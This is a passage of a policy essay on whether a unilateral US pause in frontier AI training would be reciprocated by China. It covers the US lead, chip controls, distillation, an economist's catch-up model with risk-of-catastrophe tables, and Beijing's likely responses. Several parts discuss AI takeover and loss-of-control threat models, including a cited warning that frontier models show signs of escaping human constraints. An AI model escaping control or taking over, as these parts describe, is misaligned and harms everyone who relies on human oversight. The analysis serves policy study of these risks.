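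In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six, and added that "the months are denser now". A six-month lead amounts to more progress when the field is moving faster.

A gap in scores can look much smaller than a gap in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. On Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag of open-weight models amounts to only eight points on scores of roughly 150, or about 5%. Most of the measurements fit a raw lead of four to eight months, but they compare released models, and American labs may be further ahead with unreleased ones.

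### Chips and borrowed progress

China is much further behind in computing power, by about seven to one on Epoch AI's figures. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the American advantage would be about elevenfold if Washington tightened export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for such controls, so it has an interest in these numbers. But *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes China's deficit as large and growing.

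Chinese labs have found ways around the chip shortage. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not legally import. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that American officials believe DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's technical report does not name the chips it used.

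Washington tightened its controls again in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

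The second way to make up for missing chips is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated uses of American outputs. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted industry technique, so the dispute is more about whether the practice is legitimate than whether it happens.

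Distillation is one part of diffusion, the progress a follower makes by using the leader's ideas, publications, model outputs and stolen secrets. Chinese researchers also use American models as tools in their own work. Most of this would continue during a moratorium on frontier training. Chinese labs could keep learning from the American models already on sale, but would have no stronger ones to learn from.

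### Would the follower slow down too?

At the end of July 2026, mtslive pointed out in *America First* that American AI leaders warn that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it, yet also say that Chinese models are good because they copy American ones. If the second claim is right, slowing frontier AI development in the United States might slow it everywhere, even without a treaty.

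The post acknowledges that the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also notes that American labs have adopted several techniques pioneered in China. Its most useful suggestion is to measure how much of each new foreign model depends on the public capabilities of American ones.

mtslive also imagines American labs releasing new capabilities more slowly while progress continues inside the companies. That might starve Chinese labs of outputs to copy and preserve the American lead. But training would continue, and Beijing might see the arrangement as a secret race.

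The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a research institute that wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence, had already raised an objection to relying on the follower's dependence in a post. The team expects the country in second place to "simply catch up and then continue development as before". It therefore thinks a halt by the leader alone would probably not be enough, and proposes an international agreement instead.

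Both arguments could be partly right. A follower might slow down as it approaches the frontier and still pass it. Neither argument settles how fast the follower would move once it had nobody to copy.

### A model of catching up

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offered a simple way to answer this. The follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, at a speed *a*, and each month it also closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap *G* between itself and the leader:

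follower's speed = *a* + *δG*

The wider the gap, the more there is to borrow. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed, so d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*). Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the gap after *t* months is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*

Here *u* is the progress the follower borrows from the leader divided by the progress it makes itself, measured at the moment of the halt. If *u* is 4, the follower borrows four units of progress for every unit it makes itself, or 80% of its total.

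To compare this with the raw lead, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. It was then covering the gap at a speed of *a* + *δG*₀, which makes the raw lead *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀). Dividing one by the other gives

catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

When the follower borrows nothing, the ratio of its catch-up time to the raw lead is 1. The ratio rises as the follower borrows more.

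In Gan's main case, the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, twice the lead. That ratio requires *u* to be about 3.9 and *δ* to be about 0.13, so the follower closes 13% of the gap each month through borrowing, which accounts for 80% of its progress. The table shows this case over the course of the pause. One unit of progress is what the follower achieved in a month before the leader stopped.

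| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed | Share of progress borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

Halfway through, the leader could still wait six more months, but more than two-thirds of the gap in test scores has closed. Anyone who looked only at the scores would think the lead was almost lost. A president might then face strong pressure to end a pause much earlier than necessary.

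On the day the follower catches up, it is moving at a fifth of its old speed. In this case it does continue, as MIRI's team expects, but much more slowly for a while. The slowdown would eventually end because, in Gan's fuller model, a developer's own research speeds up as computing power grows and as better models help with the research. Fitting that model to the same six and 12 months gives a *δ* of 0.106 and a borrowed share of 81%.

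### Where the 12 months came from

The 12-month figure is a judgment by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the group estimates that the raw lead is four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

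Gan assumed that catching up would take a year and worked backwards to the estimate that China borrows 80% of its progress. The 80% therefore can't serve as evidence for the year, and nobody has measured it. It is also very sensitive to the raw lead. A 12-month catch-up time implies that China borrows 94% of its progress if the lead is four months, but 58% if the lead is eight months.

The formula is safer to use in reverse, to calculate how long a rival would take to catch up given different shares of borrowed progress.

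| Share of progress borrowed | Catch-up time with a 4-month raw lead | With a 6-month raw lead | With an 8-month raw lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 25% | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 15.4 | 20.5 |

Borrowing has to be very high before it makes a much longer pause possible. Even if half of China's progress came from the United States, which would be a high level of dependence, a six-month lead would allow a pause of only about eight months.

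The compute gap offers a rough check on the 80%. In the fuller model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so four times the compute doubles the speed. To make catching up take 12 months, Gan has to assume that the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. The leader could reach that speed with 1.7% of its compute.

China seems to have far more than that. If the American advantage is between seven and eleven to one, China's own research should run at 30–38% of the American speed. Gan also tried nearby speeds with the same six-month raw lead, and catching up took 9.1 months at 27% of the American speed and 7.6 months at 42%. On these figures, eight or nine months looks more plausible than 12.

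This check has weaknesses. Chinese labs may get less research out of each chip, because they have to combine domestic, smuggled and rented ones. They may also use a different share of their chips for research. And the square-root rule is an assumption. But a year still seems near the optimistic end for the United States.

Washington could lengthen the catch-up time by slowing China's own research, for instance with export controls, or by making American work harder to copy. In the 12-month case, a 10% cut in either China's research speed or the diffusion of American work adds about 0.6 months. Cutting China's research speed by 25% raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. Either would help, but neither comes close to the years that Lifland thinks safety requires.

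The formula fits theft less well because it treats borrowing as a steady flow, and a spy who copied a finished AI model could close most of the gap in a day. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state. If they race ahead without better security, China might get each new model soon after they do. Pausing mainly to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead over China by the time AI surpassed human abilities.

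### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down instead of halting can keep its lead forever, provided it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader advances at a steady speed *ν* and the follower's own research at speed *a*, the gap approaches (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*. This level is negative only when *ν* is less than *a*, in which case the follower eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader reaches its goal first.

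In the main case, *a* is 0.2, so the leader could cut its speed by four-fifths and never fall behind. At half speed, however, the gap would settle at about 2.2 units instead of six, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to just under seven. A country that slowed down for a long period would therefore have less time for a complete halt later, when it might need one more.

In Gan's fuller model, the square-root rule lets the leader stay ahead while using very little of its computing power to make models more capable. At full speed, it uses 50% for this. It needs only 0.86% to keep its lead indefinitely, but at 0.5% the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

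This threshold depends heavily on assuming that the follower's own research is so weak. If China's research is as fast as the compute estimates suggest, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 4.5–7% of American compute. That would still be a drastic slowdown from 50% but would leave much less room for error.

### What the extra months could buy

A pause is worth more if it makes AI safer as well as delaying it. To estimate how much safer, Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, the risk of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI comes partly from having powerful systems in use and partly from each step up in capability. Safety research reduces both risks for every later system.

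If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the chance falls to 29%. If it instead uses all its compute to serve customers during the pause, the chance is 71%, and the leader also loses its lead.

The two pauses differ so much because safety knowledge grows at different rates in the model. In the first, safety research gets 55% of the leader's compute instead of the usual 5%. Knowledge then grows a little over twice as fast as usual, and after a year the danger at every later level is about 11% of what it would have been. In the second, customers get all the compute, and safety research continues at half its usual rate because of the model's assumption that half of it needs no compute of its own. After a year, the later danger is still about 60% of what it would have been.

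The year-long pause delays the leader's finish by only five months, from month 18 to month 23, because its compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause and it restarts with four times as much. In the model, the danger of a step up depends on its size and not its speed, so the fast restart adds no risk. If a sudden jump is more dangerous than a gradual one, 29% is too low.

These percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. The AI Futures Project had suggested, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed race carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover and that good American regulation could reduce it to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan chose the strength of safety research so that a 12-month pause would produce the same reduction in a simpler version of the model. The benefit of pausing is therefore largely built into the model. If the full-speed risk is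 25% instead of 75%, a race carries a global risk of 28%, and a pause can reduce the risk by much less.

### If the follower keeps going

The 29% also depends on the assumption, in Gan's main version, that the first country to reach the end of the period ends the danger from both programmes, for example through a defensive intervention. If the follower's programme runs to completion regardless, the risk is 94% after a 12-month pause and 99% in a race. This is close to what worries MIRI's team, since one careless project is enough to cause the disaster.

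A defensive intervention that ended China's AI programme would be hard to distinguish from the domination that Patell and Guest want the United States to renounce. To reduce the risk to 29%, the United States would have to use its lead in the way Beijing fears most. If it reassured Beijing by credibly promising not to, it would give up most of the safety the pause was meant to provide, unless China also made its own programme safer.

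China's own safety work could greatly reduce the risk after an American pause. The 94% estimate is based on China learning about safety half as fast as the United States does at full speed. If China learns equally fast, the risk falls to 62%. If it learns at half speed but also adopts half of what the Americans learn, the risk falls to 47%. American labs could encourage this by publishing their safety research, and they could start without an agreement.

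### Four rules for slowing American developers

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to slow its own industry, roughly from the simplest to the most difficult:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
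3. A rule that companies may use only older models to help with AI research, perhaps ones they finished training at least nine months before.
4. A maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, which outside assessors would estimate for each company.

The group recommends the second or the third. It thinks the fourth would be best if a government could run it well. It sees the first as a stopgap, and would like to reserve some compute for safety during the pause. But inspectors would then have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much work does both. The pause that is easiest to enforce is therefore very close to the one that leaves a 71% risk in Gan's model.

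Gan tested versions of all four with the follower racing. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe in each case. It also includes a rule that only moves compute from customers to safety, without slowing anyone down.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Risk if both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
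| Pauses for 12 months, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps racing, but raises safety to 25% | 57% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The last two rules reduce the danger from the leader's own models. Without a rival, it falls from 75% to 65% under the ceiling and to 68% under the rule about older models. But both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, and two very powerful programmes run at the same time for months, one of them with much less safety knowledge. The follower's part of the global risk rises from 13% in a race to 47% under the ceiling. Minimum compute shares spread the delay over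 the whole period, so less of it falls at the most dangerous stage.

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule comes out worst in Gan's calculations. The group wants most of the delay to come late because it thinks smarter AI systems can help with safety research, so each extra month would achieve more. Gan assumes that a month of safety research produces the same amount of knowledge at every stage, which leaves out this main argument for waiting. A model in which safety research became more productive over time could well rank the rules differently.

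The ceiling he tested is also more rigid than the one proposed by the AI Futures Project, which would relax the limit if China accelerated. The last two rules do harm only if the leader's victory ends the danger. If both programmes run to completion, the ceiling carries the same 99% risk as a race, and the rule about older models carries slightly less.

Apart from the full pause, the rule that looks best allows 5% for capability research. But if China's research is as strong as its share of compute implies, 5% is close to the point at which the follower would eventually overtake. Some of the safety research might also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that this would be equivalent to another 5% for capability research, which would help preserve the lead but weaken the slowdown.

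If the winner can end the danger, raising safety research to 25% without slowing down cuts the risk from 80% to 57% and preserves the full lead. Beijing would learn nothing from this about American willingness to hold back. But a government that cared only about safety and thought China would never reciprocate might reasonably start with this approach.

### When to use the lead

The best time to pause depends on how quickly AI improves. If the dangerous period lasts 18 months, Gan finds that the leader should pause at the very beginning. If it lasts 36 months, the best pause begins almost 15 months in, and the risk is still 49% afterwards, compared with 87% in a race. A government would have to choose when to pause without knowing how long the dangerous period would last.

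The AI Futures Project is confident that strong measures should begin around when AI fully automates software engineering. Its members give median forecasts for that milestone ranging from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to begin sooner. An early pause could use up some of the lead before the lead was most valuable. But a government that planned to wait might change its mind, or might still be arguing about whether AI had reached the milestone after AI had passed a more dangerous one.

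## How would Beijing read an American pause?

Gan models China as a programme that runs at a given speed. But if the United States paused, Chinese officials would choose how to respond based on what they want from AI and what they thought Washington was trying to do.

### What the leadership wants

Beijing may not be racing towards superintelligence. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. They want to spread AI through factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. China's 2017 national AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative both have this purpose.

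The spending figures seem to support the view that China is concentrating on efficiency and adoption rather than racing. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital. A country that couldn't get enough chips for a race would have to concentrate on efficiency and adoption, whatever its leaders wanted. State spending is better evidence of what Beijing wants, because Beijing decides where the money goes. A new $138 billion national venture capital fund has robots and other physical uses of AI as a key target.

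Beijing is also working hard to end the chip shortage. Chan compares its drive for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chips in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90% of that market.

Some Chinese developers talk as if they were in a race. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To the blogger, Chinese companies now seem to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

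Chinese commentators also take pride in catching up. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), lists the test results of Kimi K3 and two other Chinese models, and concludes that China is closing the gap faster than before. This is one commentator's view, not a statement of policy.

Beijing could want both to catch up and to spread AI widely, since better models are also more useful in factories. Even a government with no interest in superintelligence would have good reason to keep training models while the United States paused. It would behave differently from a racing government only once it reached the frontier and had to decide whether to go further. No Chinese developer seems to have been in that position yet, so the evidence about Beijing's aims is weakest on the most important question, which is whether it would push past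 the frontier.

If Chan is right, Beijing would at least give up less than Washington under a moratorium, because it would not restrict deployment, which Chinese policymakers care about most.

### How much the official texts count

President Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026 is the most authoritative statement, but also the most general. His four points were, in order, openness and innovation, risk awareness, exchange between civilisations, and global governance. He wanted AI to be safe and controllable, but that is compatible with almost any speed of development.

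On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. This is probably stronger evidence than any essay, because the agency helps decide government policy. But a developer can meet safety standards and still train ever stronger models.

The most striking text is Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival.

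According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) repeated it eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), so the journal's editors evidently stood by it. But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

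The rest of the essay gives little reason to hope that China would copy a pause. Qing Yuan wants innovation and risk control to advance together, while leaving industry room to experiment, and suggests that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Qing Yuan also blames unilateral export controls for damaging trust between the great powers and holding up joint work on military AI and risk assessment.

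Qing Yuan argues in the Party's journal that no single country can manage the dangers of AI. That is a reason to negotiate, but not obviously a reason to follow another country's unilateral halt. If the United States presented a pause as a warning about those dangers, the argument would still help, because Chinese officials could accept the warning without contradicting the journal.

A less authoritative commentary published on *Qiushi*'s website the same month, *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (2026) ("Building a global open-source AI ecosystem together"), accused unnamed countries of "technological hegemony" and of trying to monopolise advanced chips, training data and computing power. It presented open models as the way for poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. A freeze could offend a reader with that view, who could easily see a halt at the current frontier as a way for the United States to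 keep the best models for itself.

### The reaction of September 2026

Beijing has never had to respond to an American moratorium. The closest case was in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the Trump administration refused.

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm efforts to govern AI, and he called for open and inclusive development. An article in the Party-owned tabloid *Global Times*, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), went further, quoting Chinese experts who thought both American camps wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance.

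Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that American companies were nervous because Chinese models had improved so fast. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others.

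These remarks are weak evidence of what the leadership thinks. Qi quoted nobody from a Chinese AI lab or the security services, and *Global Times* tends to be more combative than Chinese diplomats. The experts were also responding to a proposal that the American government had already rejected. Under it, the United States would have tightened chip controls while slowing down, which isn't quite the same as a pause.

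But Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down." If every leading American lab stopped frontier training and China could confirm it, that would count against Ma's explanation. It would still be consistent with Li's, because companies that were failing to get results might stop to save money.

A pause would answer another common objection, that the United States does not act on what it says about AI safety. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told an interviewer before the May summit that many Chinese security and defence scholars see American safety talks as a trap to slow China down. Their evidence was that Trump was loosening the rules at home, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Jiang, who supports continued talks, summarised their complaint as "the US is talking about one thing but doing the other".

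Washington would have a hard time persuading Chinese officials that a pause would last. One contributor to a collection of comments from Brookings experts, reprinted by Iran Daily (2026), wrote that many Chinese analysts expect a return to a more competitive American policy, either after the 2026 midterm elections or when Trump leaves office in 2029. On this account, Beijing is using the time until then to strengthen its position. Officials who think this way would treat an American pause as more time to do so.

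Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the September reaction probably reflects relations between the two countries rather than a permanent position. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer suggests Beijing may change its mind as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. On this view, an incident at Moonshot or DeepSeek might influence Beijing more than any American gesture.

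### Chip controls and the frozen lead

Export controls make a pause safer for the United States but less convincing to China as a sign of restraint. They slow Chinese research, so the United States loses less of its lead with each month of a pause. That makes pausing easier even for a government that only wants to stay ahead, so a pause is weaker evidence of good intentions.

Beijing could see a halt combined with tighter controls as an attempt to freeze the race while the United States is winning. Chinese analysts already interpret the controls this way. In May, researchers at Fudan University wrote that Washington's chip debate was about keeping American dominance and preventing China from catching up. Their example was an article in which Anthropic urged the United States to slow China's AI development. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slowdown four months later, Chinese readers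 had some reason to think he was concerned about China's progress as well as the dangers of AI.

The American government has shown little concern about sending mixed messages. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival the same day.

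If the US dropped the controls, China would have free access to American chips and could catch up much sooner, and Congress would be less likely to accept a pause at all. Chan thinks the controls have slowed China in the near term but have also pushed it into building its own chip industry, which may help it in the long run. If he is right, the controls would be more useful during a short pause than a long one.

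How much extra time they would add is uncertain. In Gan's 12-month case, slowing China's own research by a quarter adds only about six weeks. That modest benefit may be worth the damage to the signal if a pause is meant only to gain time for safety work, since Chinese suspicion would then matter little. If the pause is meant to open a negotiation, the harm from that suspicion could far outweigh the extra six weeks.

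### Amodei's bet on the Party

In a post that AsiaOne reported in December, Amodei said a realistic slowdown would combine restraint in the democracies with tighter controls, and would rely on China to limit itself because AI threatens the Communist Party.

This approach is attractive because it doesn't require the two governments to trust each other. The United States could slow its labs and tighten its controls without Chinese consent, and the Party would act out of self-interest. There is some evidence that Chinese leaders worry about the dangers of AI. The Guardian article that Leicht and Singer cite for Guo's remarks has a headline about China's spy chief warning of a threat to Party rule. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, and the *Qiushi* essay goes beyond the usual official language.

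If the Party did not limit itself, the plan would still have gained some time. It would achieve less than Amodei hopes, but perhaps no less than an ordinary American pause with export controls.

A government that is afraid of losing control of AI won't necessarily slow its development. It can license models, censor them, restrict who uses them or keep the strongest ones for itself, and none of this requires less training. Qing Yuan recommends monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses. The Party might want AI that is both more obedient and more powerful.

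Fear for the Party's survival could also make China speed up. If Chinese leaders thought American AI could help overthrow them, they would see falling behind as more dangerous than building a risky system of their own. Amodei's plan therefore works best if the Party fears its own AI more than America's. But the plan's export controls would strengthen the Party's fear of American AI, because they are evidence that Washington wants China to stay weaker.

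The argument also implies that Americans have no reason to offer the Party anything in return for restraint, since China would limit itself anyway. Chinese officials who read Amodei's post could conclude that slowing down would get them nothing from Washington.

### Four responses

Beijing could respond in roughly four ways. It could limit its own frontier training in return, carry on as before and gain ground, accelerate in the hope of taking the lead, or catch up first and then discuss a mutual halt as an equal.

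| Response | What would point to it | What could mislead observers |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocate | Regulators order labs to cap or postpone their largest training runs, and China lets outsiders check | A shortage of chips could delay new models in the same way |
| Pocket the gain | New models appear at the usual intervals, and officials praise safety but set no limits | China would behave in the same way if it planned to negotiate after catching up |
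| Accelerate | The state pools chips from several companies, labs stop publishing their strongest models, and recruiters pursue researchers in America | China was already expanding its chip industry before the pause |
| Negotiate from parity | Officials discuss limits in private but put off the starting date, and ask Washington to lift chip controls first | Talks of this kind could simply be a way to gain time |

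Beijing's easiest response would be to take the advantage without reciprocating. Just before the September summit, Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagined Xi answering an American request for a slowdown by telling the Americans that if they fear losing control of their AI, they should do something about it. Xi could say the same about a unilateral pause, and even praise it, without changing anything in China.

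Chinese labs already seem short of chips, so extra money or political urgency could not speed them up much at first. The state could still concentrate the available chips in one project. It would have the strongest motive to do this if it read the pause as proof that American developers had found something powerful, or as a sign of weakness that might not last.

Negotiating from parity would best fit Chinese complaints about unfairness, because China could accept a freeze without accepting permanent second place. But serious talks would then begin at about the time the American lead ran out. Lifland might accept that, since he thinks safety needs many years and therefore a deal. Bessent would see it as the defeat he warned about.

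American intelligence agencies would have trouble telling these responses apart for the first few months, and tighter chip controls would make it harder. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double if it loses its overseas computing power, so a Chinese slowdown during a pause could reflect either restraint or a shortage of computing power. If China did choose to hold back, the United States might credit its own chip controls instead.

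Beijing might also carry on at first, then slow down after a frightening incident in one of its own labs. An American government that expected a response within weeks might end its pause before that happened.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Before Trump and Xi's first meeting of the year, in Beijing in May, analysts thought China was unlikely to accept significant guardrails, according to Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump Xi meeting*. The two leaders agreed to start government talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called these the first such talks under the Trump administration and quoted a prediction that the opening session was unlikely to solve any major problems.

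Singer was fairly hopeful that week, and wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that 2026 was a much better time for such talks than 2024. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) at Brookings advised both governments to keep their ambitions low. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they recommended that experts exchange technical practices instead of negotiating an arms control deal, and that the talks leave out export controls. This might protect a fragile dialogue, but it would also exclude the subject that makes Chinese officials most suspicious of an American pause.

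Experts interviewed for *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) did not expect a deal at the September summit in Washington, even though the heads of the leading American labs had just called for a slowdown. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published two articles on the subject on the same day. *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026) urged the leaders to put the threat from frontier AI at the top of their agenda. The other was *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), though the rest of its title warned readers not to dismiss the two leaders.

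The Center for American Progress had hoped that month's AI talks would send a serious signal, arguing that important groups might not engage with pacing until Washington or Beijing made it a priority. The Trump-Xi summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents but no major breakthroughs (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When reporters asked about regulating advanced AI, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

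Bessent's speech in early November was more cooperative than his remarks about pausing would suggest. He told a New York audience that the United States and China would compete but should also reduce shared risks (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

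Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs found that China's short official record added little detail. The two leaders are due to meet for the fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

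In three meetings, the two leaders agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge of major military operations. None of these commitments limits AI training. The talks could still affect how Beijing interprets a pause, because American officials could use them to explain it privately beforehand. Gorbachev's 1985 nuclear test moratorium suffered from a lack of such preparation.

### If China paused first

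If Beijing banned frontier training, Washington would probably not be impressed, since Chinese labs are still behind the frontier. Halting all large training runs would be a real sacrifice for China, but American officials could find reasons to discount that too.

If China paused AI development, American officials could say it had run out of chips. Bessent has said that Chinese companies order few of the American chips they are allowed to buy, and that China's own chip industry is probably "many years behind". He would see a Chinese pause as proof that export controls work, and so perhaps as a reason to tighten them. Ma similarly explained American talk of slowing down as a sign that the United States was struggling.

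Others in Washington would suspect a trick. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's fear that an American pause could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials with these views would probably see a Chinese pause as a chance to extend the American lead. Anyone who shared Amodei's theory could say that the Party had paused only to protect itself.

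Arbel and Tokson argue that treating AI as a race can itself create a security dilemma. It also makes restraint hard to recognise, because officials who are sure their rival is racing are likely to explain a halt as exhaustion or deceit.

China could make its pause more convincing if it also stopped publishing its strongest open-weight models, which it values doing more than frontier training. These models win customers abroad and support China's claim to speak for poorer countries, so withholding them would reduce its influence, and outsiders would notice at once. But American and British testers would lose their best chance to examine Chinese models, and Washington might conclude that Beijing was hiding them.

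## Which terms would make a pause invite reciprocity?

The United States can choose how a pause ends, who may inspect it and what American companies do in the meantime, though it can't choose how China interprets the pause. These terms determine how much the United States loses if China ignores the pause, and how much China gives up if it joins.

### Four designs

| Design | What it costs the United States | What it shows China | How China could exploit it | How it ends |
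|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended halt | More of the lead each month, without limit | A great deal if it lasts, but little on the first day | Catch up without responding | By a political decision, perhaps in a panic about Chinese progress |
| Fixed-term halt | A known part of the lead | Little, if the term is short compared with the lead | Wait for the date | Automatically |
| Pause renewed only if China matches it | Part of the lead during the first term, and much less once China has stopped too | Willingness to lose something first | Do just enough to win each renewal | At the next renewal date, unless China has matched it |
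| Conditional offer | Nothing until China accepts | Little, because a government that meant to race could make the same offer | Drag out the talks while training continues | It may never begin |

The renewable pause seems the most likely to be reciprocated. Unlike a conditional offer, it involves a real sacrifice, and China loses the benefit of American restraint if it doesn't respond by a set date. Osgood's GRIT involves a longer wait for a reply, which may be too long if the American lead in AI is only a few months.

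Conditional offers have already met suspicion in China. Researchers at Fudan University examined Anthropic's proposal that leading labs in several countries stop together, subject to verification. They saw it as part of a broader corporate strategy that also included defence work and cybersecurity.

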